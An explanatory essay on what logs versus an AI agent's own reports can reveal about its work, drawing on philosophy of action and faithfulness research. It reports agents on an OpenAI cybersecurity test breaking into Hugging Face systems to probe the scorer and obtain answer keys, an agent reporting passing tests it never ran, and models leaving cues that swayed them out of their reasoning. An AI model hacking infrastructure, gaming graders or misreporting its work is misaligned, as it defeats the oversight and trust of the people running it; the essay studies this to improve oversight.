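# What only an AI agent's own account can supply about its work

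## Two kinds of evidence about an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like read a file, run a command or open a web page. The user typically does something else while the agent works, and afterward has two kinds of evidence about the work: records that software kept of the agent's actions as they happened, and the agent's own description of what it did. One argument for asking for a description is that records cannot show why the agent took an action, which alternatives it rejected, which attempts it abandoned, what information it relied on, or what it did where nothing kept a record. Whether this argument holds depends on what each kind of evidence contains and on what it means for a record to leave a question unanswered.

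### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that carries out its requests and returns the results. *How Claude Code works*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in this sense for Claude Code, a program that lets the company's Claude models work on a user's computer.

The harness first sends the model the user's task, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The text available to the model when it produces an output is its context. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a single request to act, such as reading one file. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and queries the model again, until the model gives a response with no tool call. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the model to fix some failing tests, which are small programs that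 check whether other code behaves as intended. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files in the second turn, then edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. The fourth turn contains only text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

That closing message is the final report. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that every turn ends with such a message even when the main product is the changed files. In both companies' descriptions, the cycle has no built-in step where software compares the message with what happened. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* leaves checking the result to the user. A run can also end without a final report if it reaches a limit on the number of turns first.

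Two features of the cycle affect what an agent can later report. An agent's context holds the history of its task, but it has a maximum size. When a conversation nears that size, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, so the stored log may hold details that are no longer in the agent's context. An agent can also pass part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, with its own context. Anthropic explains that the subagent's tool calls never enter the first agent's context, which receives only a summary. A final report that covers delegated work is therefore based partly on what the subagent wrote.

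### What software records

A system record is evidence of actions or changes, produced by software and not written by the agent. An account is anything the agent writes about its own work, before, during or after it. System records come from several layers of software, and no layer records everything.

The harness is the nearest to the agent. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine. Codex stores each tool call with the tool's name, the exact arguments and an identifier. The tool's output carries the same identifier, so a reader can match each command with its result. Organisations can also have Claude Code export such events to their own monitoring systems, but they must switch this on (Anthropic, *Monitoring*). The export includes an event for each prompt, model request, error and tool result, and a counter records their order within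 the session. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' stated plans and final reports with the tool-call logs from 5,851 coding sessions, because the harness, not the agent, writes the logs.

A harness log doesn't record what happens inside a tool call. If the agent runs a script, the log holds the command and the text the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the other programs it started. The operating system can record those events, as well as network connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects all three kinds of event with a tracing tool.

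Version control systems such as git save successive versions of a set of files. Comparing two versions shows which lines differ, but not edits that the agent made and reversed between them. Claude Code keeps a finer record, separate from git, by copying each file before editing it. These copies cover only files, so restoring them does not undo an agent's changes to a remote database or a deployed service.

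Some of these materials contain both records and accounts. A log is a system record even though the agent wrote the commands and code in it, because software recorded that the agent sent each command at a particular time and got a particular result. A comment inside the code, or the message attached to a saved version, is an account because it describes the work, whichever software stores it. A system record is independent evidence about an agent only if the agent cannot alter it.

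### Reasoning text, a mixed case

Many current models write reasoning text for themselves before they act, in which they restate the problem, try an approach, check intermediate results and drop what fails. This text belongs with the agent's accounts because the model wrote it, even though a harness may store it in sequence with the tool calls, where it looks like part of the log. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the feature, describes the reasoning as generated content, like the answer that follows.

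Reasoning text has an advantage over the final report because it is contemporaneous. The agent writes it at the time of the action and writes the final report afterward. Short progress messages between tool calls are contemporaneous too. In *Reasoning models*, OpenAI asks developers to label these messages as commentary so that software does not mistake them for the final answer.

Users who open a log to find out why an agent did something can seldom read its raw reasoning. Anthropic's interface never returns the raw text. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field with an encrypted copy that the harness passes back so that the model can resume. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies a summary only on request, and Codex stores that summary next to an encrypted version of the reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which others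 can run themselves, do output their raw reasoning in a separate channel, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Only 11.5% of the sessions of ordinary work that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and the median entry was 40 characters long, which is more consistent with summaries than with verbatim reasoning.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that test scores show what an agent achieved and that "only logs reveal how and why." This appears to conflict with the claim that records cannot show reasons, mostly because they define logs differently. They include the model's reasoning in the log, and they value it because intent often appears there before any action reflects it. If the reasoning text is instead counted as part of the agent's account,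 the log still shows how the agent proceeded, but most of the evidence about why is in the account.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, a company's monthly sales report shows the wrong totals, and an employee asks an agent to fix it. The script that produces the report uses a time-zone setting to decide which day a sale falls on, and a database join to combine rows from the orders and suppliers tables. A faulty join can drop sales or count them twice. The harness stores the results of every tool except the browser, for which it keeps only the address and length of the visit. Its log is below.

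| Step | Tool call | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the report script | Text of the script |
| 2 | Read a wiki page on time zones | Text of the page |
| 3 | Change the time-zone setting | Edit applied |
| 4 | Run the tests | Tests fail |
| 5 | Restore the time-zone setting | Edit applied |
| 6 | Open the supplier's web chat | Address; four minutes |
| 7 | Change the join | Edit applied |
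| 8 | Run the tests | All tests pass |

The agent then reports: "Fixed the join; all tests pass." Nothing in the log contradicts this. If the employee compares the files before and after, the only difference is the join, because step 5 cancelled step 3. The supplier may have a transcript of the chat, but the employee has none. Five questions remain open:

1. Why did the agent change the join?
2. Which other repairs did it consider and reject without trying them?
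3. Which attempts did it abandon? Steps 3 to 5 look like one, but they do not settle whether the agent gave up on time zones as the cause or only on that particular setting.
4. Which information did the change to the join rest on: the script, the wiki page, the failed tests or the chat?
5. What did the agent and the supplier write to each other?

### Why a record can leave a question open

A more careful reading of the log would not answer these questions. The argument for the first question is as follows.

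1. A record determines only those facts on which all possible runs that leave that record agree.
2. Two possible runs can leave the same record and differ in the reason for an action.
3. Therefore no analysis of that record alone recovers the reason.

The first premise is close to a definition. A fact about a run is *fixed by the record* if it must be the same in any two runs that leave the same record. Let R(x) be the record that run x leaves, and let F(x) be the answer to some question about run x. A record r fixes the answer if F(x) = F(y) for all possible runs x and y with R(x) = R(y) = r. If the log above is accurate, it fixes the fact that the tests ran after the last edit, because no run without that step would have left those eight lines. Such facts are worth looking up because an agent's report of them can be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report of "All tests pass"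 from a session in which the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which the two runs support. In one run, the agent changes the join because the script's text shows that it discards orders from unlisted suppliers. In the other, the agent changes it because an employee of the supplier mentions in the chat that the firm has new account numbers. Both runs leave the same eight lines. Storing the chat would distinguish these two runs, but it would not distinguish the first from a third in which the chat is the same and the agent changes the join because the tests count rows and a different join would produce the count they expect. Models generate output with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different reasoning and still end in the same edit.

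Published work on other kinds of evidence gives the premise some support. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor that sees only system events can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered it. Neither case concerns a full tool-call log, but the same reasoning applies because it requires only that two different runs can produce the same evidence.

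If an agent acted for different reasons in two runs but left identical records, an analysis of those records has no basis for telling the runs apart. Whatever reason it gives for both will be wrong for at least one of them. A more sophisticated method would not help, because its input would still be the same for both runs.

If nearly all runs with this log change the join for the first reason, an experienced analyst can still usually guess the reason correctly. A fuller record may also settle what this one leaves open. The agent's own account may not settle it, because two runs that changed the join for different reasons could end in the same sentence about it. An account helps only to the extent that its content depends on what happened.

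### Three meanings of "only"

The claim that only the agent can say what a record lacks can be read in at least three ways, some much stronger than others.

On the strongest reading of "only", the agent's account supplies information that nobody else could know. Few things meet this standard. The harness assembles the context, and Bolin describes Codex sending the conversation history with each new request, so nearly everything an agent could consult about its task has passed through software that could store it. The exceptions are whatever happens inside the model as it produces text and the reasoning that providers return only in encrypted form, though the provider itself can decrypt that reasoning. In the sales example, the best candidate is the agent's reason for changing the join, but being the only source would not make the agent's account reliable.

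The statement may instead mean that nobody else recorded the matter, as with the chat. The supplier took part in it, and the harness could have kept the text under another setting. The employee depends on the agent here only because of a choice about logging.

On the weakest reading, other evidence exists and asking the agent is just the way to the answer that takes the least work. Someone who wants to know whether the agent ever touched the time-zone setting can ask it or read eight lines of the log. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the median log had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims, so asking saves considerable reading. Anyone who doubts the answer can still check the log.

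## Why an action was taken

When the employee in the sales example asks why the agent changed the join, they may want to know what the agent was trying to achieve, what reasons it saw for the change, or what actually caused the edit. Records help answer some of these questions more than others, and an agent's account can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Purpose, reason and cause

The purpose of an action is the result the agent is trying to bring about. The agent's reason is what it thinks makes the action worth taking. The cause is what actually led to the action. In the example, the purpose may have been correct totals, and the reason may have been that the script discarded orders from unlisted suppliers. The cause could have been discovering the discarded orders, a remark in the supplier's chat, or a trained habit of suspecting joins whenever totals are wrong.

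Philosophers worked out these distinctions for people. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) separates that sense, which concerns a person's reason for acting, from two others, which concern causes and evidence. Saying that a man left a lecture because he needed coffee gives his reason for acting. Saying that the lights went out because a fuse blew gives a cause. Someone who says the cafeteria has french fries today, and points to the sign when asked why, is giving evidence. Logs often show causes, as when an error message identifies the missing file that made a command fail.

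Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. He is at once moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's supply and poisoning the people who live there. If he intends the poisoning, his answer each time he is asked "Why?" comes one step closer to it. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's *Intention*, notes that these answers reverse the order in which the man would reason from his end to the means. An agent's actions form similar chains. It runs the tests to see whether the new join works, tries the join to correct the report, and corrects the report because the employee asked. The harness stores the command and the request but not the purposes that connect them. Those purposes distinguish an agent trying to produce a correct report from one trying only to make the tests pass.

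Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives a more exact account of reasons. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts these as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Davidson therefore ties each reason to a description. A *primary reason* for an action A under a description d must consist of the agent's favourable attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that A, under d, has that property.

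Someone can know an action's purpose without knowing the full reason for it. If James goes to church to please his mother, he may do so because he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it his duty. A blog post, *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, describes a similar gap in an agent's work. A customer-service agent looks up a customer's orders, the return window and the refund policy, then refuses a refund. Its purpose was plainly to settle the request, and the log contains every text it consulted, but the company still can't tell the customer why the agent refused. The post overstates the difficulty when one clause of the policy obviously applies. But if several clauses could have led to a refusal, the log doesn't show which one the agent applied.

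A person can also have a good reason for an action and yet do it for a different reason or for none. Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason only if the reason helps to cause the action. Anscombe had denied that motives are causes, but according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's essay made the causal view dominant. If Davidson is right, an agent that says it edited the script because the script discarded orders may be wrong about its reason, even if the script did discard them and the agent had read the relevant lines. Experimenters can test such claims by changing what a model reads and checking whether its action changes too.

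However, knowing the cause would not always reveal the purpose. Speaks's guide *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (2004) quotes a later example from Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose.

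The distinctions are useful even if it remains disputed whether a language model has wants and beliefs in the way people do. One can still ask what result an agent's steps were aimed at, what the agent cited in support of them, and which part of its input led it to take them.

### One command, two purposes

At step 8 of the sales example, the agent runs the tests, they pass, and it stops. It may have run them because it doubted that the join was at fault, or because it had already traced the missing orders to the join and wanted to confirm that the repair was finished. The command and the result are the same in both cases.

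An agent may run tests to try out a guess or to confirm a diagnosis. A pass is equally good evidence about the code in either case, but knowing the agent's purpose lets the employee judge how much thought went into the repair. If the agent was guessing, it found a change that satisfies the tests but may have no idea why the totals were wrong. If it was confirming a diagnosis, it already had an explanation, which the employee can examine. The employee can't tell which happened from "Fixed the join; all tests pass", because that report would be accurate in both cases.

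The purpose also determines whether a step was a mistake. Anscombe compares a shopping list with the list made by a detective who follows the shopper and notes what he buys. As Thompson explains, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A harness log is like the detective's list. If an agent edits the script for last year's report, an accurate log contains that edit whether the agent chose the file deliberately or mistook it for this year's.

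### A tool that requires a reason for every call

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, designed a coding agent that has to resolve this ambiguity as it works. His Epistemic Agent (2026) must give a written reason with every tool call. When it runs a shell command, an instruction to the operating system, it must also declare one of seven types:

| Declared type | What the command is for |
|---|---|
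| collect-info | Looking at something without changing it |
| test-hypothesis | Finding out whether a current belief is true |
| change-state | Making a lasting change that belongs to the task |
| verify | Producing evidence that finished work is correct |
| setup | Installing or preparing something the work needs |
| revert | Undoing an earlier change that proved wrong |
| cleanup | Removing the agent's own temporary files |

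Tools for reading and editing files need no declared type, because the choice of tool already shows the kind of act. The type of a shell command depends on the agent's situation, not its wording. The same test run is a test-hypothesis if the agent expects a particular failure and a verify if the agent is confirming finished work. In one demonstration, the agent declared an ordinary run of a repaired script as change-state. The label was correct because the script writes the summary file the task required.

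The harness checks each call before running it. It refuses a call that has no type, a type outside the list, or a reason shorter than 20 characters. For a test-hypothesis call, the reason must also include the belief under test and what would refute it. If the harness refuses a call, the agent receives an error message and has to submit the call again. The harness adds each accepted call to a journal with its type, reason and outcome.

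Software can also compare the declared type with the command. If an agent declares that it is only collecting information but the command deletes a file or installs a package, software can detect the contradiction without understanding the task. It can also detect a revert that touches a file no earlier change mentioned. These comparisons can expose a false statement about what kind of act a command is, but not about why the agent chose it. An agent that deletes the wrong file and correctly labels the deletion change-state would pass these checks.

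The best evidence for the method comes from a failed run. A weaker model was repairing a script that summarises orders. In its reason for a test-hypothesis call, it wrote that there should be 4 unique customers and named them. The script's documentation specified the distinct names across all orders, which would have been 7. The run ended one call later, and the checking program reported 4 where 7 was expected. A supervisor reading the reasons could have caught the error before the checker did, but the error was not visible in the commands. The stated belief is credible here because the script's output matched it.

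This was a single run, and Monperrus does not compare it with a run of the same agent without the requirement. He reports that a stronger model mostly avoided declaring hypothesis tests, and his breakdowns of two successful runs contain none. He takes this as honesty, since the model did not invent hypotheses to fill in the form. But a model that chose labels because they had fewer conditions would do the same, and some of the calls marked "verify" in its journal would then be tests of uncertain hypotheses.

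Monperrus concedes that a stated reason is a claim about an intention, not evidence of one. A model can write a plausible reason for a bad command, and his checks would not stop one that deliberately made reasons up. The requirement does ensure that the claim is written before the result is known, so the agent can't adjust it to fit the outcome. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* also recommends early statements because a reason written before the action may have influenced it. In the calls Monperrus prints, however, the reason comes after the command. If the model also writes them in that order, it has already composed the command when it writes the reason.

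### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. It concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and less to steal answer keys.

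The agents' situation makes this plausible. Many had tasks that could not be completed in the required way, and agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. They did not simply submit those answers, because they believed the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer. So further answers would have been of little use to them, but information about the scorer might have helped.

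OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Someone who knew how the scorer worked and saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble seeing why they attacked. Davidson observed that a belief explains an action whether or not it is true. The investigators learned of the agents' false belief from what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

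OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To study motives, the investigators had AI agents label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, with several labels allowed per agent. The labelers marked 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or transcripts of other runs, 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. They also marked 25 as wanting to reset the software they were supposed to attack, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

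Some of these labels are not purposes. An agent could be trying to obtain information about the scorer, but an assignment from another agent is not a purpose. The assignment might be the agent's reason for joining or merely what prompted it to join. Anscombe uses "because he told me to" as an example of an answer where the line between a reason and a mental cause is not sharp.

When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or transcripts. METR is cautious about these figures. It believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and it found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful. The investigators also did not have time to check the labels in detail. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers. They made errors,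 often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and may have been deceptive without the investigators noticing.

There is fairly strong evidence that almost all of these agents were interested in the scorer, since the labels agree with the agents' circumstances and with passages of reasoning that the investigators read themselves. The evidence that they wanted scorer information more than solutions is weaker. It rests on the 60–30 split, which the investigators did not check closely, and on the fact that answers alone were of little use to the agents.

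### Whether stored reasoning text makes asking unnecessary

METR's investigators reached their conclusion without questioning any of the agents involved. They could not have questioned the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They relied instead on text the agents had written during the attack. One could therefore object that nobody needs to ask an agent why it acted if the harness stores its reasoning.

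The objection is largely right about asking an agent for its reasons. But reasoning text from the time of the action can contain a purpose that the agent has since lost from its context or would leave out of a final report. The agents in this incident also seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had less reason to tailor it to the scorer.

An agent's reasoning text is part of its own account, even when the harness stores it, so a motive found there still comes from the agent. The harness's records can show that the agent wrote a certain sentence just before a certain command, but not that the sentence is true or that it names what led to the command. Storing the reasoning saves people from having to ask the agent why it acted, but they still depend on its own words.

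Most people also can't obtain the raw reasoning that METR used, and the summaries that some providers offer can omit the clause that gives the reason. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI cited intellectual property and limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked where it was unsure of the meaning. Readers of the public report can't check the motive labels against the full transcripts.

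A complete record can be too long for people to read in full. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to other models. A one-sentence reason attached to each call, as in Monperrus's design, is much easier to review. Sometimes, though, an agent changes a join without writing out any reasoning. The employee can still ask why, but the agent will largely reconstruct its answer from the same steps the employee can read in the log.

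### Inferring purpose from a pattern of actions

A second objection is that the agent's words are unnecessary because its purpose should be visible in what it does. Anscombe would have had some sympathy with this. In a passage that Speaks quotes, she argues that an enquiry into intention should first consider what a man actually does, though many would consider it last. Frey (2023) reads her as holding that people can typically observe one another's intentions in acting and ask for clarification when they are uncertain.

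The inference works if the possible purposes predict different actions. Suppose someone has to decide between purposes A and B after seeing a pattern of actions E. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the pattern, and the first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second factor measures how much better A predicts the pattern than B does. The log is informative about purpose when this factor is far from 1, but when it equals 1 the odds don't change, however long the log is.

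Sometimes the order of an agent's steps is enough to suggest or rule out a purpose. An agent that runs the tests before editing anything cannot be confirming a finished repair. One that changes a single setting at a time and reruns the same test after each change is almost certainly looking for the source of a fault. In the sales example, an agent that wanted correct totals might have compared the new report with the suppliers' invoices, which would have been wasted effort if it only wanted the tests to pass. In that case, it might have edited the number of rows the tests expect. Either step would have told the employee a good deal, but the log shows only a change to the join followed by a test run, which would be expected from an agent with either purpose.

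The Hugging Face investigators had this problem on a much larger scale. An agent might look for another agent's transcript to find a solution or to learn how the scorer worked, and the search would be the same either way. What the agents did with the material afterward might have shown which motive they had. But a large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably before they had settled on a way to submit their work.

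The odds an engineer assigns before seeing the log also need a basis. An engineer who has watched an agent for months may know that it usually diagnoses a fault before changing anything, and can reasonably assume that it did so this time. But the engineer could have learned this only from runs where something showed whether the agent had diagnosed the fault or guessed, such as an unusual sequence of steps or the agent's own explanation. Financial auditors face a similar difficulty when the accounting treatment of an item depends on what managers intend to do with it.

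Someone who controls the agent's environment can set up a situation where the purposes would lead to different actions. The employee could repeat the task with tests that pass whatever the join does. An agent that only wants a pass would probably stop at once, while one that wants correct totals should keep looking for the fault. Strictly, the result applies only to the new run. A model's output varies between runs, so an agent that looks for the fault the second time may still have wanted only a pass the first time.

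## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose that after the agent has finished, the employee in the sales example asks why it changed the join, and it answers that the script was discarding orders from unlisted suppliers. The answer is faithful if the discarded orders were what influenced the edit. It can be unfaithful even if the agent isn't trying to mislead, because by then the agent may have no better evidence about its earlier steps than the employee has.

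### What the agent has to go on

When a language model explains an earlier step, it works from the text in its context and from its weights, the numbers set during training. As it processes the text, it also computes activations, large sets of numbers that encode what it has worked out at each point. Later steps can draw on earlier activations through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the context. Activations can hold things the model never wrote down, such as a suspicion that did not reach the reasoning text. Whether the server stores them makes little difference, because the same model will compute nearly the same values again from exactly the same text. But the values can differ a lot if some of the text is missing or a different model reads it.

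| What the agent has when the employee asks | What it could know that a reader of the log could not |
|---|---|
| Its full context, with reasoning text and activations | The reasoning it wrote, and anything its activations hold that it never wrote |
| Its context without the earlier reasoning text | How it tends to act in such a situation |
| A shortened summary of the work | Any reason the summary preserved, and how it tends to act |
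| The log alone, as a fresh copy of the model | How it tends to act |

An agent with its full context is best placed to say whether its stated reason is the real one. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a model OpenAI trained to confess misbehaviour can, while confessing, access all the internal processing behind its original answer, including what it never put into words. They leave open how much this access helps, and suggest testing this by checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own transcripts than about another model's.

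Whether an agent still has its reasoning text when someone asks why it did something depends on the model. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards keep their earlier reasoning by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to Claude Haiku 4.5, keep it only until the user's next message. These older models still have their reasoning when they write the final report, but a later question such as "Why did you change the join?" is a new message, so asking it removes the text that would best answer it. The employee may then know more about the reasoning than the agent does, because these models show the user a summary of it by default and the agent never receives that summary.

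Newer models can lose their reasoning too. If a harness switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the second model can't read the first one's reasoning, and the interface drops it. The employee's question then goes to a model that didn't make the edit. On some recent models, rewriting the standing instructions or an earlier message also invalidates the reasoning that follows the change. Anthropic's interface rejects a request containing invalidated reasoning unless the developer chooses to have that reasoning dropped. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning with each response by default, but developers who manage the conversation themselves must send it back to keep it.

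After a long task, the agent may have only a summary of its earlier work. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes that summary. In the simplest arrangement, the next request contains only the summary and the new instruction, so no earlier reasoning remains and the model "thinks afresh". Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that developers can also set rules to clear old tool results or old reasoning. The agent then knows less about its run than someone reading the full log, apart from any reason the summary happened to preserve. Any explanation it bases on the summary depends on an earlier account of the work.

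OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that people aren't meant to interpret. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", so the agent may keep information about its reasons that the employee can't inspect. xAI also replaces the history with an opaque item, which leaves out verbose tool output.

A fresh copy of the model that reads the log has no information about the run that the employee lacks. It may still be good at predicting how a model like itself would have acted, but it would be relying on general tendencies rather than a memory of the run. An agent that has lost its reasoning text is in almost the same position. It can recompute activations for the remaining text, but without the reasoning they will differ from the ones that produced the edit.

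### The same problem in people

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, none mentioned the pair's position.

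K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that people report their thinking reliably when they say aloud what they are attending to during a task. Reports are less reliable when people are questioned later or asked about causes they never attended to. By this standard, an agent's reasoning text is more believable than its answer to a later question. The comparison with people can't show how reliable either is, but researchers have tested models directly.

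### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first answer, but when asked to explain a choice, they generally gave some other reason, much as the shoppers had with the stockings.

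Later versions of the test add the cue to a question directly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the explanation in each of these cases acknowledges the cue.

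The faithfulness rate is the fraction of switches with an acknowledgement. The switch is the evidence that the cue had an influence, although some switches might have happened anyway.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this kind of test to models that write reasoning text before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025) did the same in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, using multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the cue's influence in 59% of the relevant cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1 still left the cue's influence out of about two in five explanations.

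Agents may omit helpful influences more often than harmful ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. If agents behave similarly, the one in the sales example might report that a wiki page had misled it but omit a remark from the supplier that had given it the right answer.

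### Cues that arrive through tools

In these experiments the cue was part of the question, whereas an agent gets much of its information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes a difference. The researchers asked 15 models whose weights anyone can download for a view on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received information about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning, which was either stated plainly or had to be inferred from raw material such as emails or browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result, with identical wording in both places.

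The researchers counted how many of the answers that followed the preference came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. A mention of the cue alone did not count. The share was lower on all 15 models when the material came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 and 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. It was also lower on every model when the preference had to be inferred.

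A low share does little harm if the model rarely follows the cue in the first place, as was true of the OLMo models when the cue came from a tool. The researchers therefore also calculated how often a model followed the preference silently:

silent adoption = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of those don't state the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. Silent adoption was higher for tool results than for user messages on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

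Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in silent adoption between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four others. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't close the gap either.

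Gema and colleagues also gave the transcripts to another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and had it score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. They measured how often it scored a random tailored answer above a random untailored one, where guessing gives 0.5. Without the reasoning text, the result was 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning raised this by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. So the reasoning helped least with information from tools, which is what agents mostly work from. It helped a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, a little in all conditions.

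The comparison between tool results and user messages is more reliable than any single rate, because a second judging model found more stated decisions for every model than the first judge did but reproduced the main differences. The researchers wrote the tool call in advance and measured which side an answer took, so the results don't show how often an agent doing real work gives an incomplete reason for running a command or editing a file.

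It is difficult to measure whether an agent's stated reason is the real one, because someone has to interpret what the agent wrote. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents in a social simulation and found that the measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the stated decision was extracted. One method searched the reasoning for the last matching phrase, and the other had the agents mark their decision with an explicit tag. A high measured rate of unfaithfulness can therefore come partly from misreading the agent's text.

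### Whether the reasoning text drives the action

A cue test shows whether an explanation leaves something out, but not whether the reasons it gives had any effect. To test that, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the output changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, though all these models are now several generations old.

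Two recent experiments found that an agent's reasoning strongly affects its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning that had led to a different action elsewhere. Across 396 of these pairs, the model gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that fitted the added reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that fitted the prompt.

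The other experiment, in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), used agents that move files, some of which are locked. The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a particular log file was locked. Without reasoning text, the model Qwen3-8B made little use of this difference. Across 114 pairs, it moved the file 18 times when the file was unlocked and 4 times when it was locked. When the researchers supplied reasoning, the model's command tended to follow the conclusion of that reasoning, even if it conflicted with the history.

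These results are compatible with the cue tests, because an agent's reasoning can lead to an action and still omit what shaped the reasoning. In the sales example, the supplier's remark about new account numbers may prompt the agent to look at how the script treats unlisted suppliers. The agent then correctly writes that the script discards their orders, and changes the join for that reason. The stated reason is a real cause of the edit, but an employee would be wrong to conclude that the agent would have found the fault without the remark.

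*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Whether the omission matters depends on the question. Someone checking the repair can confirm in the code whether the script discards orders, but someone deciding whether agents should take instructions from suppliers needs to know about the chat.

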